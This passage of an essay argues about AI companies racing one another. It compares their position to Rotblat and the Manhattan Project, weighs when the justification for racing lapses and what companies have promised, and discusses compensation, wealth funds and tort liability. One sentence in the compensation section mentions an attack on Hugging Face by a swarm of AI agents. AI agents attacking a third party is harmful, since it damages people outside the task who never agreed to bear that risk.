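OpenAI's third condition requires roughly this calculation, which makes the clause much better than a simple promise to match rivals. But OpenAI does the calculation itself and decides what counts as "meaningfully". If every company had such a clause, each could loosen its safeguards a little in response to the last company that did, and all could end up with much weaker safeguards than any would have chosen alone.

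### How an outsider could tell

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, and restraint that costs a company nothing may not seem like restraint. But a delay can cost nothing for two very different reasons.

Anthropic may have planned to start in January anyway. Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training as part of its normal cycle. If so, the delay would make nobody safer.

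Alternatively, the delay might do Anthropic little harm because OpenAI had slowed down by about as much. Both companies would then keep their places in the race and reach dangerous capabilities later, which is the purpose of pacing. The people at risk have no reason to want Anthropic's shareholders to lose money.

The sacrifices a company makes are still evidence of what it will do when safety conflicts with its other interests. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that it sometimes has less choice than it seems.

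Jacob Young, replying to Archimedes, expects a whistleblower would expose a fake delay. That offers some protection, but a manager could give staff a plausible technical reason for starting in January. The evaluators inside Anthropic could check whether its earlier plans gave November as the starting date and how it used its chips in the meantime. The rest of us can see in a year whether the staff who moved are still doing safety work.

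We could also learn from whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days just after a rival releases a better model. A rival may do so soon, because Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. In January, Anthropic will have to decide whether its progress on security and alignment is good enough to start pretraining. If it published its standard for good enough progress before deciding, outsiders could see whether it had met that standard or lowered it.

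## The duty to stop when the threat recedes

If someone attacks you with a knife, you may fight back, but you have to stop once he drops the knife and runs away. The blows you have already struck are still justified. Walzer similarly condemned the later bombing of German cities because the danger that had justified the early raids had passed.

A justification that rests on a threat ends when the threat ends. A company that races to keep AI out of worse hands therefore has to keep checking whether somebody worse is still likely to build it first. If that is no longer likely and the company keeps racing, its leaders are doing an ordinary wrong, however good their reasons were when they started.

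People are bad at noticing when their reasons for acting no longer apply. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb, and almost all of them stayed after that fear had ended.

### Why Joseph Rotblat joined and left

In February 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had tried to forget the idea, because he didn't think scientists should make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might have fewer scruples, and that Hitler could win a war with such a bomb.

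That spring Rotblat moved to Liverpool to work under the physicist James Chadwick. He went back to Warsaw in August to fetch his wife, Tola, but she was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought her unfit to travel (Brown, 2025, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*). He returned alone shortly before Germany invaded. He never saw her again, and she died in the Holocaust.

After Germany overran Poland, Rotblat decided to work on the bomb. He reasoned that if Hitler had one, the Allies could stop him from using it only by threatening to retaliate. This was a modest version of the racing argument, because Rotblat wanted a bomb so that nobody would use one, and the Allies only needed theirs by the time Hitler had his.

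He reached the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944 and saw how much effort the bomb required even from the Americans, whose industry the war had left intact. He concluded that Germany probably couldn't build one. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily.

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were America's allies and were dying by the thousands every day fighting the Germans. Towards the end of the year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before. He wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to go home.

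The head of intelligence at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of spying and of planning to fly from England to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved most of it, but he had broken a security rule by visiting someone in Santa Fe. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. His colleagues therefore did not hear the case for stopping from Rotblat, the only person who had acted on it.

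Rotblat had talked to some of the scientists who stayed, and he talked to others after the war. The reason they gave most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate over the bomb's use should wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all three groups as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let somebody else decide what to do with their work.

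### What historians doubt

Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, now calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than Rotblat's essay suggests, "but no less noble". *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports Brown's argument that the project pushed Rotblat out. Some French scientists working for the Allies wanted to return to Paris and see their old boss, a known Communist, and this caused a row between Britain and the United States. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing the non-British members of his team, and Rotblat had insisted on remaining a Polish citizen. Rotblat himself warned readers that he had left out personal matters, which he said were not unimportant.

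*Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) adds that Rotblat's papers contradict parts of his account. He wrote, for example, that a box containing all his documents vanished on the train to New York, yet many of his papers from Los Alamos survive.

Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, pointed out in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Rotblat stayed for eight months after the dinner where Groves's remark shocked him. Another reader replied by citing a later statement in which Rotblat said that Chadwick told him about an intelligence report on Germany in late 1944, and that he asked to leave a few days later. The news about Germany therefore probably mattered more to his decision than Groves's remark.

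These doubts don't affect the moral argument. Germany had no bomb project whether or not Chadwick wanted Rotblat gone, and everyone who had joined because of Germany had the same reason to reconsider. But they do make it harder to rely on conscience. Rotblat is supposed to be the only scientist who quit, and if Chadwick was also encouraging him to leave, perhaps nobody left because of conscience alone.

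### How a purpose changes without a decision

The physicist Richard Feynman also joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat, and he stayed after Germany lost the war. In a 1981 BBC interview, excerpted on Hacker News, he said it never occurred to him at that point to reconsider what he was doing. He judged that he had behaved "immorally, I would say", and explained, "I simply didn't think, okay?"

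Feynman described the same thing in a recollection on the quotation site Quotewise. After the first successful test, everyone at Los Alamos held parties, and Feynman sat on a jeep playing the drums. Only Bob Wilson, whose group Rotblat had worked in, sat moping about the terrible thing they had made. Feynman objected that Wilson had got them into it. Looking back, Feynman said they had started for a good reason and then found that working hard towards something was a pleasure, "and you stop thinking, you know; you just stop."

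The work at Los Alamos continued unless somebody stopped it, so nobody had to decide to change its purpose. A reason for staying only had to be good enough to quiet a doubt. The most common reason was to check some calculations, though few people would have agreed to build an atomic bomb for that. People in a race could ask themselves whether their current reason for continuing would have been good enough to make them start.

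A new reason can pass this test. Someone could have defended building the bomb from the beginning as a way to end the war with Japan, but that defence needed its own evidence. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, cites an official American survey of 1946 which concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs or an invasion. Historians still dispute that conclusion. A scientist who drifted from fearing Germany to fighting Japan never had to consider whether Japan would surrender without the bomb.

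The people in charge may never have shared the scientists' purpose. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project already favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, and historians have found no sign that anyone systematically considered using it in Europe. In March 1945 Groves recorded a conversation in which he and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Rotblat had seen that race as the only reason to build the bomb. Groves also worried that if anybody balked at using it, the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work would suffer.

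An engineer who joins an AI company to keep the technology from a worse developer could be in Rotblat's position, working for people who would carry on even if there were no worse developer to beat. She may also be the last to learn that the race is over. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit who learned that Germany had no bomb, so that the scientists would keep working. AI companies likewise have better information about their rivals than their staff or the public do, and a reason to publicise the alarming parts.

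### Four changes that would end the justification

For an AI company, at least four changes would remove the justification for racing:

1. The rival it fears falls far behind.
2. The rival becomes no more dangerous than the company itself.
3. A workable agreement restrains them both.
4. The company's own system turns out to be too dangerous.

If the rival falls far behind, the company loses its justification for speed before it loses its justification for building AI. A company with a twelve-month lead can stop for several months and still be ahead. A bigger lead is useful only if the company needs more time for safety work, and in that case it should be using the time it already has.

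The second and fourth changes end the justification sooner than their wording suggests. Company A has a 40% chance of winning, and its racing adds 2 percentage points of risk whoever wins. If those two figures stay the same and the companies' systems become safer or more dangerous, the total risk changes like this:

| What has changed | Risk from A's system | Risk from the rival's | Total if A races | Total if A stops |
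|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 25% | 23% | 25% |
| The rival is safer | 15% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The rival is safer still | 15% | 18% | 18.8% | 18% |
| A's system is more dangerous | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A's system is more dangerous still | 22% | 25% | 25.8% | 25% |

Company A is no longer justified in racing once the two systems are within five points of each other. A would still be the safer company and could honestly say so, but its advantage would be too small to justify the hurry it causes.

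If Amodei's Race to the Top works, and Anthropic's example makes its rivals nearly as careful as it is, Anthropic will have removed its own reason for racing. Anthropic could reply that its rivals would become careless again if it stopped. That may be true, but Anthropic would have to show that their good behaviour depends on its being in the lead, even though Amodei himself says that a company can get others to improve while behind them.

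The table also assumes that if A left the race, the rival would lose all the extra pace that A had caused. If the rival kept up half of it from habit, A would be right to continue until the gap between the systems had narrowed to two and a half points, and A's earlier racing would have made it harder to stop.

A workable agreement has to bind the rivals a company fears, and each side must be able to check that the other is keeping it. No such agreement exists yet between the United States and China. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't slow anyone's AI development. If a workable agreement appeared, a company that stayed outside it would become the danger that everyone else was racing against.

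### How far behind China is

Estimates of computing power suggest that China is a long way behind. *Huawei Horinger* (2026, updated November 6), by the research group Epoch AI, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Epoch estimates from satellite images, company disclosures and other evidence that the centre has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* puts this at about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow by about three quarters by early 2028.

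Chip production is a better guide to each country's computing power than a comparison of two sites, and it shows an even wider gap. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work well, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives Nvidia an overall advantage of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so Huawei would be catching up but still far behind.

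There is evidence on the other side:

- China can buy chips as well as make them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.
- Developers already run popular models on Chinese chips and are beginning to train on them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined by Tech Buzz China, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.
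- Poor software is part of what holds Chinese chips back, and engineers can improve software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but says they can train on worse ones at a higher cost.

The most important counter-evidence is how close Chinese models are to American ones. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months most of the time, which is small compared with a hundredfold advantage in chip production. Chinese developers may be making better use of the chips they have. They also learn from American models, which would make their position weaker than it looks. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, warns that a competitor who got close by copying you can't necessarily overtake you.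 He thinks anyone who races has to keep accurate intelligence on the other side, because otherwise they may be racing a rival that is only following them.

China is far behind in computing power and fairly close behind in models. This weakens the case for going as fast as possible, especially if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. But the threat has not receded as completely as Germany's had by December 1944, because Germany had given up and China is still building AI. A small chance of a shortcut kept even Rotblat at work for most of a year. Since there is always some chance of a shortcut, a company that wants to rely on it should say how large it thinks that chance is and what evidence would lower its estimate.

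If the rival Anthropic really fears is OpenAI, which is close behind, China's weakness would not justify stopping. Anthropic should then base its case on OpenAI's faults, without citing China. The Manhattan Project under Groves changed enemies without reconsidering whether to go ahead, and an AI company can do the same whenever the first rival it named falls behind.

### What the companies have promised

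Saunders advises anyone in a race to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop, and to plan how they would do it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made promises of this kind. A useful promise needs a clear trigger, somebody impartial to judge when the company has reached it, and some way to make the company comply.

| Promise | Trigger | Who judges | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
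| OpenAI would stop competing and assist another project (2018) | A safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first | OpenAI | Nobody named |
| Anthropic would pause training (2023) | Its models become more capable faster than it can make them safe | Anthropic | Anthropic, which could rewrite the promise |
| Anthropic would match its recommendations for the whole industry (2026) | It is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same | Anthropic | Anthropic, which can rewrite the promise |
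| Anthropic would stop (Amodei, 2026) | It comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely | Anthropic | Nobody named |

In its charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised to help another careful project that was close to succeeding, and suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise was admirable, and it follows directly from the racing argument, because competing with an equally careful developer that is about to succeed only makes everyone hurry.

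But the charter left the details to be decided case by case, and OpenAI could easily avoid the commitment by judging that a rival wasn't "value-aligned". Altman and Musk founded the company because they didn't trust Google, so it was unlikely to conclude that Google shared its values. Saunders, who worked at OpenAI, thought the clause was mostly unrealistic.

Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles do not mention stepping aside. Instead, OpenAI acknowledges in them that it is a much larger force in the world than it used to be. Leaving a promise out of a new document isn't quite the same as withdrawing it, but OpenAI has promised to be open about changes to its principles, and the omission of a promise to stop competing deserves an explicit explanation. If OpenAI dropped the clause because no rival is careful enough, it should say which rivals it considered.

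The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

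Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company therefore separates what it will do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

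This reasoning is sound if the racing argument is. In the table of risks above, A should sometimes continue with a system that is more dangerous than anyone would like, because its rival's is worse. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause before it had to, since it also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and added an exception for the case it feared, with an outside body to decide when the exception applied.

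A member of Anthropic's board defended the change as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek legend, Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A company makes a firm promise early for the same reason. Feynman stayed in 1945 without ever thinking about whether he should, and a date in his diary for reconsidering would have helped him more than a flexible policy.

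Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its July policy, it plans to attempt ambitious security research once it meets that threshold, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and publish a risk report that an outsider has reviewed. These precautions are worthwhile, but under the original commitment Anthropic would also have had to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

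In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The policy always allowed for revision, but a promise to stop gives the public very little protection if the company may withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive.

Amodei's promise is the vaguest. He writes that he believes people can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Very little evidence could force him to change his mind, because something can be possible even if nobody knows how to do it. His head of alignment science said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and this didn't trigger the promise. The promise also covers only the last of the four changes. Amodei has not said what Anthropic would do if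 China fell years behind or OpenAI became just as careful as Anthropic.

Company A could promise something more definite: "Every three months, outside assessors we don't choose will estimate how dangerous our next system and our rivals' systems are. If they find that ours is less than five points safer, we will stop training more capable models within 30 days. Our safety trustees can order this without the founders' consent." The assessors would often be unsure, so the promise would have to say what A does when they can't agree. The safest rule would be for A to stop unless they find that its racing helps, since A is the one asking to put people at risk.

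### Whether stopping hands the lead to somebody worse

A careful company may object that if it stops, a careless one will take the lead. Often this amounts to claiming that the threat hasn't receded. A company that claims this should produce the evidence, and it may well be right to continue. The objection has no force when the rival is no more dangerous than the company, or when an agreement holds the rival back too.

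A company can also stop racing without closing. Saunders thinks sending everyone home would be unrealistic for an AI laboratory and wouldn't help. He suggests moving people from making models more capable to making existing ones more reliable and building products with them. The company would keep its staff, income and chips, and could start again if the threat returned. Rivals would catch up somewhat, which is a real drawback, but one that a company with a comfortable lead can accept.

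The hard case is a company, A, whose own system has become very dangerous but whose rival's is even more so. Suppose A's system has a 40% risk of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 50% risk. By racing, A would reduce the total risk from 50% to 48%. The racing argument implies that A should keep building something that may well kill everyone, which is a good reason to look for a third option.

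A could stop and announce why. Suppose that doing so had some chance of persuading governments to halt every developer, and that a halt would remove the risk. Stopping would then be safer than racing if that chance were above 4%, because 4% of 50 is the 2 points that A gains by racing. With the original figures of 25% and 23%, the chance would have to be above 8%. So the more dangerous the technology becomes, the less likely a general halt has to be for stopping to be safer.

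Company A might doubt that it has even a 4% chance. It could also warn people about the danger and keep racing. But people have discounted AI companies' warnings for years because the companies keep building, and a warning from a company that gave up its main business would be much harder to dismiss as advertising.

Rotblat never had to make this calculation. He was one scientist among thousands, and his departure hardly affected the project, so nobody could blame him for handing the bomb to Hitler or credit him with saving anyone in Hiroshima. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the closest parallel among AI researchers, though Coxon was free to tell everyone his reasons.

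An AI chief executive is more like Groves. Rotblat wrote that nobody would have expected Groves to wind up the project as soon as Germany was defeated. But Groves answered to a government at war, and the head of a private company has no such orders to obey. Because his decision could change who wins, he needs better evidence before he stops than an employee does, who mainly gives up a job by leaving too early. He also does far more harm than an employee if he carries on without a reason.

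Employees can have a director's power if enough of them act together. Rotblat asked why the many scientists who had joined because of Germany did not quit when he did. If they had, Groves would have struggled to finish the bomb. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies have signed July's call for pacing. If their employers' reasons for racing lapse and their leaders don't notice, these employees could stop much of the work.

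## Compensation and the sharing of benefits

A company that stops racing no longer endangers people, but it has not yet done anything for those it harmed. Two well-known cases, one invented and one real, suggest that you can owe someone money for an act that was entirely justified.

### The cabin and the dock

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a sudden mountain blizzard who breaks a window to get into a locked cabin and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone thinks the hiker was justified in breaking in but should still pay the owner for the window, the food and the furniture.

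The Minnesota Supreme Court decided a similar case in 1910, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* The steamship Reynolds had just unloaded at a dock in Duluth when a storm grew too violent for any tug to take it out. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, doing $500 of damage. The court agreed that prudent sailors would have done the same, but still made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense.

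Two judges dissented, arguing that a dock owner who does business with ships accepts the risk of storms. An AI company might make a similar argument about its paying customers, but not about people who have never used its products.

Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that if you burn the furniture in someone's cabin to survive a blizzard, you have to pay the owner because the furniture was still his. The blizzard made it permissible to burn the furniture but did not end his right to it, so you infringed that right without violating it. If he had told you beforehand to help yourself, you would owe him only thanks. On this reading the debt is a moral remainder, and Eggert likewise holds that permissible acts can create duties to put things right.

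Other philosophers, such as Phillip Montague, deny that owing compensation proves that anyone infringed a right. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib reads the dock case as one of unjust enrichment, in which the shipowner has to pay because he would otherwise keep a benefit at someone else's expense. On this reading, fairness requires the payment even if the crew wronged nobody.

The two readings can give different answers. Suppose the Reynolds had wrecked the dock and then sunk anyway. The dock's owner would have lost just as much, but the ship's owner would have gained nothing, so it is hard to see what he would owe if the debt depends on his benefit. Thomson's reading handles this case better. Or suppose you broke into the cabin to save a stranger you had found in the snow. The stranger should pay if the debt falls on whoever benefits, but you should pay if it falls on whoever infringes the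 right.

Company A would say it is in the same position as the stranger's rescuer, because it races to protect everyone. It could also cite *Surocco v. Geary*, an 1853 California case. During a great fire in San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up a house to stop the flames from spreading. The court held that he didn't have to compensate the owner, who would have lost the house to the fire in any case. A likewise claims to act for the public and to replace a danger that people would have faced anyway.

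However, Geary gained nothing from the explosion, while A's owners expect to make a fortune. If fairness is the reason for paying, A has to share that fortune. If Thomson is right, it has to pay the people it harms. A owes something on either view, but how much and to whom depends on which view is right.

### Paying before or after the harm

When a window is broken, both sides can see the loss and put a price on it. Racing exposes people to a risk of loss, and if all goes well, nobody will have any damage to show. But if people have a right not to be put at risk, A still owes them something even then.

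There are two ways to pay for a risk. Suppose a ship has a one in 100 chance of doing $500 of damage to a dock. The shipowner could pay $5 in advance, whatever happens, or $500 afterwards if the damage occurs. Either way, the shipowner pays $5 on average.

For most harms it is better to pay compensation afterwards. The money goes to the people who lost something, and nobody has to agree on how likely the harm was. The attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents is a good example, because the victim is easy to identify, can add up its losses and is dealing with a company rich enough to pay.

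Compensation cannot work after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it, and no court would be left to order it. It also fails for much smaller catastrophes. If an AI system killed 100 million people and a court awarded only $100,000 for each, the total would be $10 trillion. According to Canelakes, Anthropic's share offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and its shares would be worth very little after such a disaster.

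A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one that would kill everyone. Paying people in advance for the risk avoids this problem, and they could use the money before any disaster happened. But somebody would have to decide how much to pay for a given risk of death.

### The price of a one-point risk

Take a company that exposes each of the world's 8 billion people to a one-percentage-point risk of death, and value each life at only $100,000. American regulators use a figure of more than $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, so this is extremely cheap. Each person would receive 1% of $100,000, or $1,000, and the total would be:

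8 billion × 0.01 × $100,000 = $8 trillion

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, reported assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which makes it the largest charity in the United States by assets. *The New York Times* obtained the tax filing and reported the figure in December 2026, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These assets would cover about 2% of the $8 trillion, or about $21 for each person on Earth.

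The one-point risk and the price are both invented, so the calculation doesn't show that OpenAI owes anyone $8 trillion. We also can't assume that people would sell their safety at a flat rate. Someone who would take $1,000 for a small risk to her own life might refuse any amount for a risk that her children and everyone she knows would die too.

It is also unclear which risk the company should pay for. At the same price, company A would owe about $54 trillion for the 6.8-point risk from its own system. Yet A lowers the total risk by 2 points, which would be worth $16 trillion to the public. A can't demand a fee for this net benefit, because people don't normally have to pay for services they never asked for, even useful ones. But it can fairly use that benefit to argue against a charge of $54 trillion.

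The calculation does show that the largest charitable fund in the country is far too small to pay people for bearing even a one-percentage-point risk. If companies had to buy people's agreement, they probably couldn't afford to race. At present the public bears the risk without payment, which in effect subsidizes the companies and their investors.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have set aside

Almost all of the Foundation's $167 billion is a claim on OpenAI itself, made up of about $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million in hand and gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. Its giving has since grown. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion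 in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million.

The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it is not subject to the American law that requires most private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year. For a fund of its size, that would be more than $8 billion a year. Its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. Its directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the commercial company's board, choose the recipients.

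OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in 2019, when it capped investors' returns (at 100 times their money for the earliest investors) and pledged everything above the caps to its non-profit. Lévesque traces its change from this "capped-profit" form to a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has a stake of about 26% however much OpenAI earns, plus rights to more shares. That may be a better deal for the non-profit if OpenAI becomes merely a very rich company, but if AI produces the almost unlimited wealth that OpenAI's leaders have predicted, the non-profit gave up most of it.

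In October 2026, Anthropic announced its own fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). It committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. It said the fund might make large donations to non-profits or pay "specific populations" directly, and cited AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem that may need bolder action. None of the fund's Anthropic shares will go to lobbying or political giving.

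According to Canelakes, Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 price. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic has not said when it will distribute anything. The board can add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. If Anthropic's value rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% of the company and more than double in value.

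The founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In October, Sataua (2026) used the latest private share price for her estimate in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. A month later, Pollard (2026) used the public offering price to estimate the pledge at $112 billion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The founders had not increased the percentage they pledged. They haven't decided when to give, how much to give at a time or who should get it.

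About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge and one for each that newer staff pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. Pollard reports that many of these employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some shares are in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but have no deadline for paying it out.

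Anthropic has already given away smaller amounts. It pledged $50 million to non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter, a community charity and a toy programme run by the city's firefighters. These are good causes, and a company may want to help its neighbours, but those neighbours face no more danger from its models than people in Lagos or Manila do.

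### Windfalls, wealth funds and taxes

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a "Windfall Clause", a binding promise by an AI company to share its profits if they ever became enormous relative to world output. Under one schedule they sketched, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

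If the world produces $120 trillion a year, a company would start to pay once its annual profit passed $120 billion. With a profit of $3 trillion, it would owe about $371 billion. The promise was meant to be easy to sign because it costs little to make while such profits seem unlikely. It gives nothing to people harmed by a company that never becomes that profitable. Anthropic would owe nothing under the schedule for the first nine months of 2026, when it made an operating loss.

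More recent proposals would give the public shares in AI companies. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman had suggested each leading company hand over 5% of its equity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes an offer of 1% to 5% for a Public Wealth Fund that would share the returns with citizens. OpenAI had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year.

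A month earlier, Stan (2026) had reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump was interested in public stakes in AI companies and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of them. No legal mechanism existed for either plan. If OpenAI is worth $850 billion, a 5% stake would come to about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans, and a 50% stake to about $1,250. People in other countries would get nothing, although they bear the same risk of extinction.

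Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want such a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. The worry about regulation is a good one, because a government that owns 5% of OpenAI loses money whenever it stops OpenAI from releasing a model. Citizens who expect a dividend lose money too, so they may be less willing to support a halt.

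In his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman proposed a stronger measure, an annual tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, paid in shares to a fund for all adult citizens. Two years of that tax would have taken about as much as the single 5% donation he suggested in 2026, and the tax would have been compulsory.

Amodei suggested a different tax to Axios in May 2025, under which governments might take and redistribute perhaps 3% of what AI companies earn when people use their models. Anthropic would have owed about $1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Companies have to pay a tax on revenue even when they make a loss, and it applies to careless companies as well as generous ones.

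| Promise or proposal | Who receives | Whether it binds | Whether it depends on winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | Causes that its directors choose | It must serve charitable purposes, but its directors largely control the timing | Yes, because nearly all of it is a claim on OpenAI |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Undecided | Partly, since Anthropic has contributed the shares but owns the fund | Yes, and the fund can get a larger share as Anthropic grows |
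| Anthropic founders' pledge | Undecided | No | Yes |
| Windfall Clause | Humanity in general | Yes, on any company that signs | Yes, because only enormous profits count |
| Public wealth fund | American citizens | Only once companies or Congress agree to it | Less so, if every leading company contributes |
| Tax on AI revenue | Whoever the government chooses | Yes, if it becomes law | No, because every company with sales pays |

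The tax does best on the last two tests, but no law imposes it. Companies have made pledges, but these leave most of the important decisions to the companies or their founders.

### Liability for harm

A person harmed by an AI system can sue under tort law instead of waiting for a gift. Lawfare argues that tort law can also help make AI companies take reasonable care.

In a November essay quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei writes that new AI laws should not replace existing tort liability, and that complying with them should not protect a company from being sued. He thinks companies should be responsible, in proportion to their fault, for harm they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". He adds that liability isn't enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. This is a real commitment for the head of a company with so much to lose, and it would benefit victims whom Anthropic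 has not chosen.

But a rule based on fault has a serious gap if Anthropic is justified in racing, because it leaves out the debts that justified wrongs create. Suppose A takes every reasonable precaution, rightly releases a model to keep a worse company from taking the lead, and the model disables a hospital's computers. A was not negligent, so under a rule of reasonable care the hospital gets nothing. The crew of the Reynolds weren't negligent either, but the shipowner still had to pay.

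Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful, would close the gap. American courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Strict liability might seem unfair to A if its racing protects everyone, but A could insure itself and pass the cost on to its customers, whereas without strict liability the hospital would bear the loss alone.

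Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to keep negligence and extend it. Courts would let people claim for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a human would in committing a serious wrong. They would also borrow product law's "malfunction doctrine", which can let a victim rely on the malfunction as evidence of a defect without identifying exactly what went wrong. That would help the hospital a great deal, since even A's researchers may not know why their model acted as it did.

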